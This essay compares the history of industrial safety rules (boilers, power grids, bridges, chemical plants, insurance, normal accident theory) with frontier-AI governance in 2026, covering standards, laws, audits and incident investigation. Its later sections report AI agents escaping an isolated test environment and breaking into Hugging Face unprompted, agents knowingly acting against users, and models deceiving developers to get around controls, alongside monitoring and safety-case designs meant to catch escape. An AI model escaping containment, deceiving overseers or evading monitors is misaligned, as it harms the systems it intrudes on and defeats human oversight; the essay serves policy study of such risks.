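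The median delay before a binding rule is 36 years, but it rises to about 70 with other reasonable starting dates. If the count starts with the first high-pressure boilers, the first public power stations and the chemical works of the early nineteenth century, the delay was about 100 years for British factory boilers, 125 for the grid and at least 150 for chemical plants. The delay also depends on which rule counts as the first binding one. Britain regulated steamboat boilers in 1852, fifty years before factory boilers, and a railway's specification bound its builders by contract as soon as they signed. In every row except the French one, though, a voluntary rule came first and a binding one followed, usually more than ten years later.

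### Do rules follow disasters?

Most of the binding rules followed a disaster, but this is weaker evidence of cause than it seems, because there was nearly always a recent disaster. North America's large blackouts came a little over six years apart on average. If they happened at random, a law passed on any given date would have about a 60% chance of following one within six years. Boiler explosions in Britain were so frequent that a boiler law passed on any date would have followed one within days.

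Those explosions went on for decades without producing a law, perhaps because they killed only one or two people each on average. The explosion at Brockton killed 58, and Massachusetts had boiler rules three years later. About 89 people died at Ashtabula, but engineers had not agreed on what a bridge law should require, and the bills failed. After the 2003 blackout, Congress already had the necessary provisions pending and passed them within two years. A disaster seems to bring a rule sooner when somebody has already drafted one and a government has the power to impose it.

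France is the main exception, although news of foreign explosions influenced its ministers. It had few boiler owners to object to rules. Fressoz adds that the Revolution had abolished the trade associations that defined good building practice and punished bad work, which left the government freer to set its own rules.

Governments now regulate some products before anyone has been hurt. *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983) describes a gradual move from courts, which compensate people after an injury, to agencies that set standards once a pattern of harm is clear, and then to agencies that require companies to get approval in advance. American regulators require such approval for new drugs, aircraft and nuclear power plants. Rules are therefore most likely to come after disasters where companies may sell a new technology without approval.

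### Who writes the rules, and who enforces them?

The grid fits the usual pattern, in which industry writes the rules and the state later enforces them. So does wiring, if insurers count as industry. The order was partly reversed for American factory boilers. Massachusetts legislated in 1908, and ASME's code followed six years later, when manufacturers wanted matching rules across states. French scientists and the US Congress wrote boiler rules without waiting for industry. Industry tends to write the first rules when it has most of the expertise and companies gain from a single rule. Enforcement does not follow automatically, and grid standards became binding only 39 years after the utilities' council was founded.

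Yates and Murphy's *Engineering rules*, a history of private standard-setting, dates the system to the 1880s, when engineers set out to prove their status as professionals. Some engineers were already extending standards internationally in that decade, according to Büthe's *Engineers as Visionaries?* Fressoz starts the history of safety standards sixty years earlier, with officials and academicians instead of private committees. Fressoz's subject is safety, while Yates and Murphy cover private standards for everything from screw threads to shipping containers. Contreras, in *Engineering Rules*, describes their book as the history of a movement, not of any particular industry.

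That difference matters because manufacturers usually have a commercial reason to follow a common screw thread. A manufacturer who departs from it loses customers because its bolts don't fit other companies' nuts, whereas a utility that ignores a rule about trimming trees saves money. The success of private standards for containers is therefore poor evidence that private safety standards will work without enforcement. The Regulatory Review's *Private Standards and Public Governance* (2019) draws a fairly modest conclusion from the same history, that private standards can complement regulation even if they do not replace it.

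In *Engineering Rules, a Review*, Strauss admires the book's detail but finds in it "some of the characteristics of hagiography", with too little about the other side of standard-setting. That side includes the steel companies that packed an NFPA meeting to keep out plastic conduit, and the neighbours who wanted a gasometer removed but got a rule that made it legal.

### When do insurers make things safer?

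Insurers did much to make boilers and wiring safer but played a much smaller part in the other three histories. One reason may be the number of claims. At the average rate of the 1860s, a company insuring 10,000 boilers could expect six explosions a year, enough to learn which precautions worked. A company insuring 200 chemical plants would expect only one catastrophe in 50 years if each plant had a 1 in 10,000 chance of one in any year. Its premiums could be badly wrong for decades before anybody noticed.

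Insurers also respond only to losses they have to pay for, which is why the early wiring rules dealt with fires more than shocks. British boiler insurers opposed compulsory inspection, but they told legislators about the injustices injured workers suffered and argued that owners should be legally responsible for explosions. Fressoz notes that this liability was good for the insurers' business, since an owner who might have to pay damages has more reason to buy a policy.

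An insurer that pays for every loss may still find something more profitable than preventing losses. *Accidents, Normal*, by the sociologist Charles Perrow, describes a large reinsurance company that discovered it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by judging risks well. It hired more traders, cut its property inspectors and encouraged the remaining ones to accept risky properties. Losses rose, but the currency gains more than covered them, and the public faced more fires and explosions.

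### Do people need to understand a danger before they write rules about it?

A strength test, a thick wall or a minimum distance can reduce harm from causes that nobody has identified. In 1823, France required boilers to withstand five times their working pressure, years before American researchers blew up boilers in a quarry to find out why they burst. Insurers wrote wiring rules while admitting that they did not know what electricity was. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of lifeboats, which are useful whatever causes the ship to sink.

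Other rules need a good understanding of the cause. Engineers had to understand flutter before anyone could write a useful limit on it, and the designers of ground-fault interrupters had to know how much current a heart can survive. A rule based on too narrow a view can also move the danger elsewhere. In 1820 the City of London stopped a gas company from dumping liquid waste in the Thames. Fressoz reports that the company switched to a dry purifying process that cleaned the gas less well, so fewer fish died but customers burned gas that was more hazardous.

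Knowledge is not enough either. Investigators warned utilities about trees long before 2003.

Lawyers disagree about what to do while the evidence is still poor. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), a law article, rejects the common advice that agencies should wait until they can confidently predict a technology's effects. It proposes that agencies be allowed to impose a temporary ban while they organise experiments, and applies the idea to fracking, e-cigarettes and self-driving cars. The ban would protect the public in the meantime and preserve the political opportunity to pass a rule.

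Huber argues the opposite, because the earlier an agency acts, the less it knows about both the danger and the benefits it may be giving up. People once campaigned to ban vaccination, for example. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, another law article, calls this problem the "dilemma of knowledge and control" in its subtitle. France had only two hundred engines and could easily impose rules on them, but it had less experience of boilers than Britain and then kept a crude thickness formula for 37 years. Britain had too many boilers to regulate easily.

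Experiments during a ban would help most with dangers that appear quickly. A few months of testing can show at what pressure a boiler bursts, but the crack that brought down the Silver Bridge took forty years to grow.

### Why old installations escape

New rules often exempt existing installations. The National Park Service's *Preservation Brief 51* says that existing, legally occupied buildings in the United States typically do not have to meet the current code, unless a local rule is retroactive or the owner does certain work. Retroactive sections are rare, according to the International Code Council, which publishes model building codes. Its example is an inexpensive requirement that California added to its code in 2013, for carbon monoxide alarms in every existing home with a fuel-burning appliance or an attached garage.

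Part of the reason is that designing safety into a new plant is usually cheaper than rebuilding an old one. Owners can also fairly say that they obeyed the law when they built. Huber puts most weight on politics. The owners of old plants know what a rule would cost them and will fight it, while people who would have benefited from a product that never reached the market do not know what they lost.

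American law often assigns the burden of proof differently for old and new hazards. An agency that wants to tighten a rule on an old hazard generally has to show that the hazard is significant, whereas a company that wants to sell a new pesticide has to show that it is safe. Huber imagines a pesticide that needs $20 million of tests and would earn its maker $19 million. The company would not submit it, even if it were much safer than the one farmers use now. Huber was arguing against a good deal of federal regulation and says little about new products that turned out to be dangerous, but the bias he describes in favor of existing products is real.

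Exemptions can also keep old equipment running longer. When Congress exempted existing coal power plants from pollution controls in 1977, the right to run without those controls became valuable, according to the Cato Institute. Suppose a country has 1,000 old plants that have 10 accidents a year in total. Without a new rule, owners replace 50 plants a year with models that are 30% safer. A rule that exempts old plants makes new ones 50% safer but so expensive that owners replace only 20 a year. Each year's replacements then prevent 0.10 accidents a year instead of 0.15.

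| Years after the rule | Accidents a year without the rule | Accidents a year with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 9 |
| 20 | 7 | 8 |
| 30 | 7 | 7 |
| 50 | 7 | 5 |

In this example the rule makes things worse for thirty years and better after that.

There are ways around the problem. Insurance policies usually last a year, and insurers can charge more at renewal, as British companies did for ageing boilers. New York got many old bridges strengthened just by asking railways for their calculations. Supplying information costs owners much less than rebuilding, so they have less reason to resist.

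### Why falling deaths are hard to credit to codes

Accidents became rarer in several of these fields after rules appeared, but materials, training and wealth were also improving, and the effects overlap. Suppose stronger steel prevents 40% of boiler explosions and inspection prevents 40% of those that remain, so that explosions fall by 64%. Inspection seems to account for 24 percentage points of that fall if the steel came first and 40 if inspection came first, and neither figure is wrong.

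Rules also change materials and designs. Railway specifications banned cast iron, and the French thickness formula favoured boilers with narrow tubes, so technical progress alone does not explain such changes. Fressoz concludes that none of state standards, owners' associations or insurance determined safety on its own. In France, the mobile steam engines that threshed grain were less safe than factory boilers, which were better supervised and maintained.

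Perrow points out that when inspectors find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, but nobody visits the plants that had both and did not explode. Knowing the outcome may also change how inspectors see a plant. American workplace inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before a toxic release. Afterwards, they called it an accident waiting to happen and fined the company.

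An industry can also avoid disasters through luck. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly if the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses had been different.

The technologies in the table are also all still in use. Airlines gave up hydrogen airships instead of finding a code that made them safe, and builders in many countries stopped using asbestos. If people learn to control five of ten dangerous technologies and abandon the rest, anyone who studies only those still in use will find that all of them became safe enough to keep.

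### Perrow's argument that some accidents are unavoidable

Perrow developed *normal accident theory* after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. It sorts systems by two properties. In a *linear* system, such as an assembly line, a failure affects the next step in an obvious way. In a *complex* system, such as a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, parts affect each other in ways designers did not plan. A system is *tightly coupled* if one failure quickly causes others and there is no time or slack to stop them. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, and a university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can usually stand in for an absent teacher.

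When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before the operators understand them. Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. They followed their training, which made the accident worse.

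A rule can require a company to guard against each single failure, but not against every combination of failures. A plant with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and about 3.9 million sets of four. Most are harmless, but nobody can examine them all to find the few dangerous ones. Adding a safety device adds more combinations. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had installed for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

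Perrow thinks management cannot easily solve the problem either. Tight coupling requires fast orders from the centre, while complexity requires decisions by the people closest to the equipment, and an organisation struggles to do both. He therefore wants society to redesign, shrink or abandon systems that are complex, tightly coupled and capable of killing hundreds of people at once.

In the mid-1980s, a group at Berkeley began studying organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. They chose American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, all of which did dangerous work with few disasters. Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability* lists what these *high-reliability organisations* had in common. Staff trained constantly, checked each other's work and had several ways to pass on urgent information. Senior staff made the routine decisions,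 but in an emergency whoever knew most decided, regardless of rank, which is an answer to Perrow's dilemma.

Roberts, one of the group's founders, concedes that most of this research "selects on the dependent variable", meaning that researchers pick organisations that already look reliable and describe what they do. Organisations that had disasters may have trained just as hard. The original team also knew little about how the three organisations had become so reliable, which took many years. American law on certifying aircraft and licensing pilots, for example, goes back to 1926.

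Dulac and colleagues object to both sides. They argue that the reliable organisations were mostly neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct mistakes, and a carrier in peacetime can cancel flying in bad weather. The space shuttle was a harder case, because its engineers had to launch with thousands of unresolved problems. This criticism does not cover Diablo Canyon, since a nuclear plant is Perrow's standard example of a complex, tightly coupled system. But one plant without a disaster proves little, because even a plant that had a meltdown every 1,000 years on average would have a 97% chance of running for 30 years without one.

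They object that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, adding backup equipment. Engineers can also use less dangerous materials, simplify the design or separate its parts, which removes combinations instead of adding them as backups do. Companies that cut their stocks of toxic chemicals after Bhopal did this. Perrow partly agrees, since he says most systems that start out complex and tightly coupled become less so over time. The remaining disagreement is whether redesign can make the most dangerous systems safe enough at a price anyone will pay.

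Few researchers have tested normal accident theory. *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) examined 70 American refineries over five years and found a statistically significant link between reliability and available resources, its indicator of coupling. This supports part of the theory, but the link would not surprise people who reject it. *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) reports criticism that the theory's definitions are imprecise and that it gives no way to measure complexity. *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Le Coze) reports that critics have also found the theory too focused on technology to explain accidents with social causes.

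Perrow defines system accidents narrowly. He excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Challenger because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each. Most of the failures in the table's five fields would be excluded for the same reason. The 2003 blackout comes closer to his definition because software faults and monitoring lapses combined with the loss of several power lines, but a rule requiring utilities to trim nearby trees could have kept the first of those lines in service.

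## AI: the standards, audits and investigations that exist so far

As of December 2026, the rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, consist mainly of voluntary standards, safety frameworks that developers write for themselves, a European law and several American state laws. Most require a developer to study its own risks and describe what it is doing about them, much as OSHA's process safety rule does for chemical plants. They rarely set a measurable limit that anyone could check, such as the minimum distance a utility must keep between trees and a power line.

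### Standards and developers' own frameworks

The main international standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. An organisation that follows it has to write a policy on AI, assess the risks and the effects on people, make someone responsible for them, and audit itself regularly. An outside body can then certify the organisation, but the organisation itself decides how much risk is acceptable. For example, a company that finds its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in every 1,000 answers could still keep its certificate if it records the problem and a senior manager accepts the risk under the company's own criteria.

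The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, relies on standards for the details of its rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and medical devices. Once the EU has formally recognised the standards, the law will presume that a company following them complies with the matching requirements. The European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. Partly for that reason, the EU in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Frontier models come under a separate part of the act.

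In the United States, NIST published an AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It is voluntary, and NIST is now updating it, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The framework explains how to identify, measure and manage risks but lets each organisation choose how much risk to tolerate.

Developers' own frameworks come closer to setting limits. They typically name dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Two testers applying this threshold could disagree about how many systems count as "many". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of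 cyber-critical capabilities* reported only "preliminary evidence" that the company's Astra model might have reached the Critical level.

A developer can also change its framework. OpenAI is rewriting its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nineteenth-century bridge builders had to follow specifications that the railway could change and they could not, whereas AI developers write the frameworks they follow.

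Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows how to measure the danger well. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 sets of AI safety tests and found that 81% covered only already known risks, and 79% mainly or only counted passes and failures. Of the 210, 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale, but none of the tests produced a calibrated measure of risk.

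In their data, for example, an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of test requests for hateful or toxic content. In a sample of real conversations, about 500 requests per million concerned self-harm and 1,400 concerned hate or toxicity. If the model refused real requests at the same rates, it would answer about 11 self-harm requests and 69 hate or toxicity requests per million, a sixfold difference despite the similar refusal rates. Even these figures do not measure how many people the answers would hurt.

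### Safety cases for AI

Even without a numerical limit, a developer can argue in a safety case that a particular model is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues proposed several kinds of argument in *Safety Cases* (2024), including that the model cannot cause a disaster even if it tries, that outside controls would stop it, and that it would behave well without those controls. The first argument gets harder to make as models become more capable.

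Suppose a developer wants to test a model's hacking skills on computers with no internet access. Since the model can hack, the safety case has to rely on controls. The developer might claim that the computers are isolated, that a monitoring system would detect an escape, and that staff would stop the test in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as an attempt by outside experts to break out. In OpenAI's July 2026 tests, the isolation failed and the company had not applied its monitoring system. A reviewer could have discovered the missing monitoring by asking for evidence that an escape would be detected.

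Some frameworks already require developers to explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable. For example, the EU's July 2025 voluntary code of practice for frontier models asks for this explanation in a report. But in most cases, the developer also decides whether its own explanation is good enough.

### Laws in Europe and the American states

The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By late November, the European Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

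The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold can be measured, but like the 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid in OSHA's rule, it determines who has to follow the rules, not how safe they have to be.

| Measure | Start | What developers must do | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for frontier models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | The AI Office can evaluate models or appoint experts |
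| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | No compulsory audit |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as in California | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Publish a framework and update it every year, report on new models | Annual independent audit |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Nothing legally binding | External auditor, by voluntary agreement |

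California's law makes a large developer's published framework enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A utility that breaks a reliability standard can owe that much per day. A developer may weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices but gives government bodies the power to check their claims. A law written this way also produces evidence for later laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, went further on 18 November, recommending that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. Random Lengths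 News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that he also wants the power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Most of these recommendations would presumably need new laws.

The federal government has mostly favoured voluntary measures. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Several bipartisan bills would make audits and incident reports compulsory, but none had passed by late November, according to *United States*, a summary by the lawyer Tam.

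Anthropic has written a federal AI safety bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if the model could foreseeably cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, in the near future. The danger would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. No test could measure these harms the way engineers measure the breaking strength of a steel bar, so experts would have to predict them and might disagree widely. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

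Australia may act sooner. On 10 November its government announced that it would legislate to require every frontier AI company operating there to maintain security controls, undergo independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, with a new regulator to enforce the rules. The announcement gave no start date and did not define which models the rules would cover (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026).

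### Who may audit, what they see and who pays

In most places anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. California passed two laws in 2026 to change this. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bans unregistered people and companies from offering audits. SB 813 directs a state agency to bring interested groups together to write standards for organisations that verify AI safety. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licences for auditors, and its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

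Illinois is the only one of these states that requires developers to undergo audits, and its law includes rules on what auditors can see and what developers must publish. Because each developer writes its own safety framework under the law, and there is no shared code like those for bridges, auditors will mostly check whether a company has kept its own promises.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a thorough audit, in which auditors would examine the model's internals, its training and the company's use of computing power, read internal records and interview staff. They would look at the whole company, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside uses it. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the paper recommends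 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and take less on trust. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to do audits at the third and fourth levels.

Audits of AI also go out of date quickly. A boiler might corrode only slightly between one year's inspection and the next, but an AI developer may change its model or the surrounding software within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to expire automatically when the conditions they depend on change.

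Outside evaluators' access currently depends on what each company offers. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to evaluate a monitoring system. They saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them and kept the devices they used in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

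Companies worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. Experts are few and often change jobs. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined the California office that receives AI incident reports, one has joined Anthropic and one has joined OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

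They also warn that auditors would depend on income from the companies they judge, as Underwriters Laboratories does. The paper calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors and for a body that can revoke bad auditors' accreditation. Many of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would benefit from more auditing. One is from UL Solutions, which grew out of Merrill's laboratory. METR avoids part of the payment problem by refusing money for its assessments, but it accepts free use of the companies' models.

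### Insurance and licences

Insurers have so far done little to set safety rules for frontier AI. In 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to demand an audit before issuing a policy, unless the company buys separate AI cover. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide such requests quickly, whether or not they approve them, and to require developers that sell to the government to carry explicit AI cover.

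A few firms sell AI insurance. The AI Underwriting Company insures businesses that use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and combines this insurance with tests against its own standard, much as Hartford combined insurance with boiler inspections. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so insurers covering them would have too few claims to learn from, as with chemical plants.

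The nearest thing to a licence for frontier developers is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. It would pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and companies would then need approval before releasing an advanced system. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. The approval would apply to the system, as it does for a new drug, not its builders. The software engineering licence, which applied to individuals, was discontinued because it attracted too few candidates.

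### Who investigated the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during internal hacking tests, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. OpenAI investigated with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood to examine how the agents had behaved.

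The three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. There was far too much material to read, so the researchers had AI systems do much of the analysis. METR's chief scientist said these systems were often "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

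OpenAI also chose what they could investigate. The agents' unauthorised activity ran from 12 May to 19 July, but the agreed period for the investigation was 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from the last week of that period. The terms excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in at OpenAI, and the company's response. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thought the investigation arguably missed the most important parts, because that break-in mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing it.

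OpenAI and the investigators published separate reports on 26 August. The investigators' report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could tell readers if OpenAI had removed something important. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important except in the cases noted in the report.

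METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies. It says it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators again, a concern that an investigator who needs no invitation would not have. METR says this worry affected some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams saw warning signs in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant those signs were. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

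OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests where the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The 30-minute limit is measurable, but it applies to the staff's response and not to the model's behaviour. OpenAI also isolated its tests more strictly and temporarily paused some training.

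OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident, so this is weak evidence about how well the monitor would detect a different incident. No regulator requires OpenAI to keep the 30-minute rule.

### An accident board for AI

The NTSB works on very different terms.

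| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation | The company, by invitation | The board, under federal law |
| Who decides what it covers | The company | The board |
| Can it compel evidence? | No | Yes |
| Who controls the published report | The investigators, after the company removes confidential material | The board |
| Can it order changes? | No | No |

The last row shows that even a statutory board depends on persuasion. After a collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, the NTSB issued 50 recommendations. The board later judged 11 of the Federal Aviation Administration's 33 responses unacceptable, as AVweb's *NTSB* reports. The public could therefore see which recommendations the regulator had not adequately addressed.

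Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, want a comparable body for AI that does not depend on developers for money or access. METR has proposed that companies keep systematic records of incidents and that independent researchers lead or review inquiries into the worst of them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what these researchers would need, including the ability to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. METR had already documented 44 incidents, across four companies, in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions.

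Two bills in Congress would each create a board to investigate cyber incidents. Under Senator Edward Markey's bill, the president would appoint the board's five members and the Senate would confirm them. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that the board could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings. Supporters of independent investigation argue that companies now have too much control over inquiries into their own incidents, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. On 18 November, a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would put a board inside the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. A majority of the board's members would have to approve each investigation, and the board could not enforce rules or assign legal liability, according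 to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

Both boards would focus on cyber incidents. They could probably investigate another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but perhaps not a model that gave false results in a safety test or helped someone make a poison.

### Reporting incidents

A board can investigate only the incidents it hears about. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger, and New York's law will allow 72 hours. But California defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and the Hugging Face break-in did neither. The break-in might still have qualified under another clause, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. That clause applies only if the deception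 shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside tests designed to provoke it. Newsom's proposals would widen the reporting rules. Federal law imposes no general duty to report.

After OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website, the government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. A review across several departments made 18 recommendations, including compulsory reports with deadlines and protection for people who report near misses. Markey's bill would set up a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses. Barkett and colleagues propose a system modelled on the one in American aviation, where pilots and others can report mistakes confidentially without the report being used to punish them. In AI, the person reporting may work for a company that would rather keep the incident private, and so few people may know about it that removing the employee's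 name does little to hide who reported it.

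## Does the pattern carry over to AI?

An ultrasound scan of his unborn child led Michael Jordan, a computer scientist and statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, to compare AI with early bridge-building. In *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, an essay first published in 2018, he writes that the scan showed white spots around the heart. A geneticist told him the spots were a marker for Down syndrome and put the risk at 1 in 20. A further test could check this, but it had roughly a 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus. Jordan found that the link between the spots and Down syndrome came from a British study ten years earlier, which used a machine with a coarser image. He suspected that the newer machine was showing harmless specks the old one would have missed. The geneticist then recalled that Down syndrome diagnoses had risen when the new machine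 arrived. The parents declined the test, and the baby was healthy.

The machine worked and the original study may have been sound, but nobody had checked whether the study's results applied to the new images. Jordan argued that people were combining data, software and human decisions into very large systems without principles for doing it safely, as people once built bridges without civil engineering. He wanted a new engineering discipline to supply those principles. In *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet"*, Grosz (2019) supported the idea, including his demand that such systems "should be built to work as claimed". However, she thought his account left out an important lesson from history.

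Some of Jordan's assumptions about AI are now out of date. His list of unsolved problems included reasoning in systems that process language and the pursuit of long-term goals. He expected people to remain better than computers at abstract reasoning about the real world for the foreseeable future. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that by February 2026 leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had told them to. Jordan worried mostly about systems that give people bad information, and his comparison with bridges fits those better than systems that act by themselves.

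His complaint about missing principles is still largely right, but that doesn't mean anyone will discover them in time. People built bridges for thousands of years before they understood the principles behind them.

### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly for continuity. They expect AI to change society as profoundly as electricity did, but over decades. A new AI method has no effect on most people until somebody builds a product with it and organisations rearrange their work around that product. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

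"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate when its maker tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor had already spotted the infection. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators can require caution where hospitals do not show it.

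Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that companies have often competed by neglecting safety, and that regulation ended such races by making companies bear the cost of accidents. American steamboats are one of their examples, but of the two steamboat acts, only the one that gave inspectors a pressure test had a detectable effect on explosions. Regulation may therefore end a race only when regulators can measure what they regulate.

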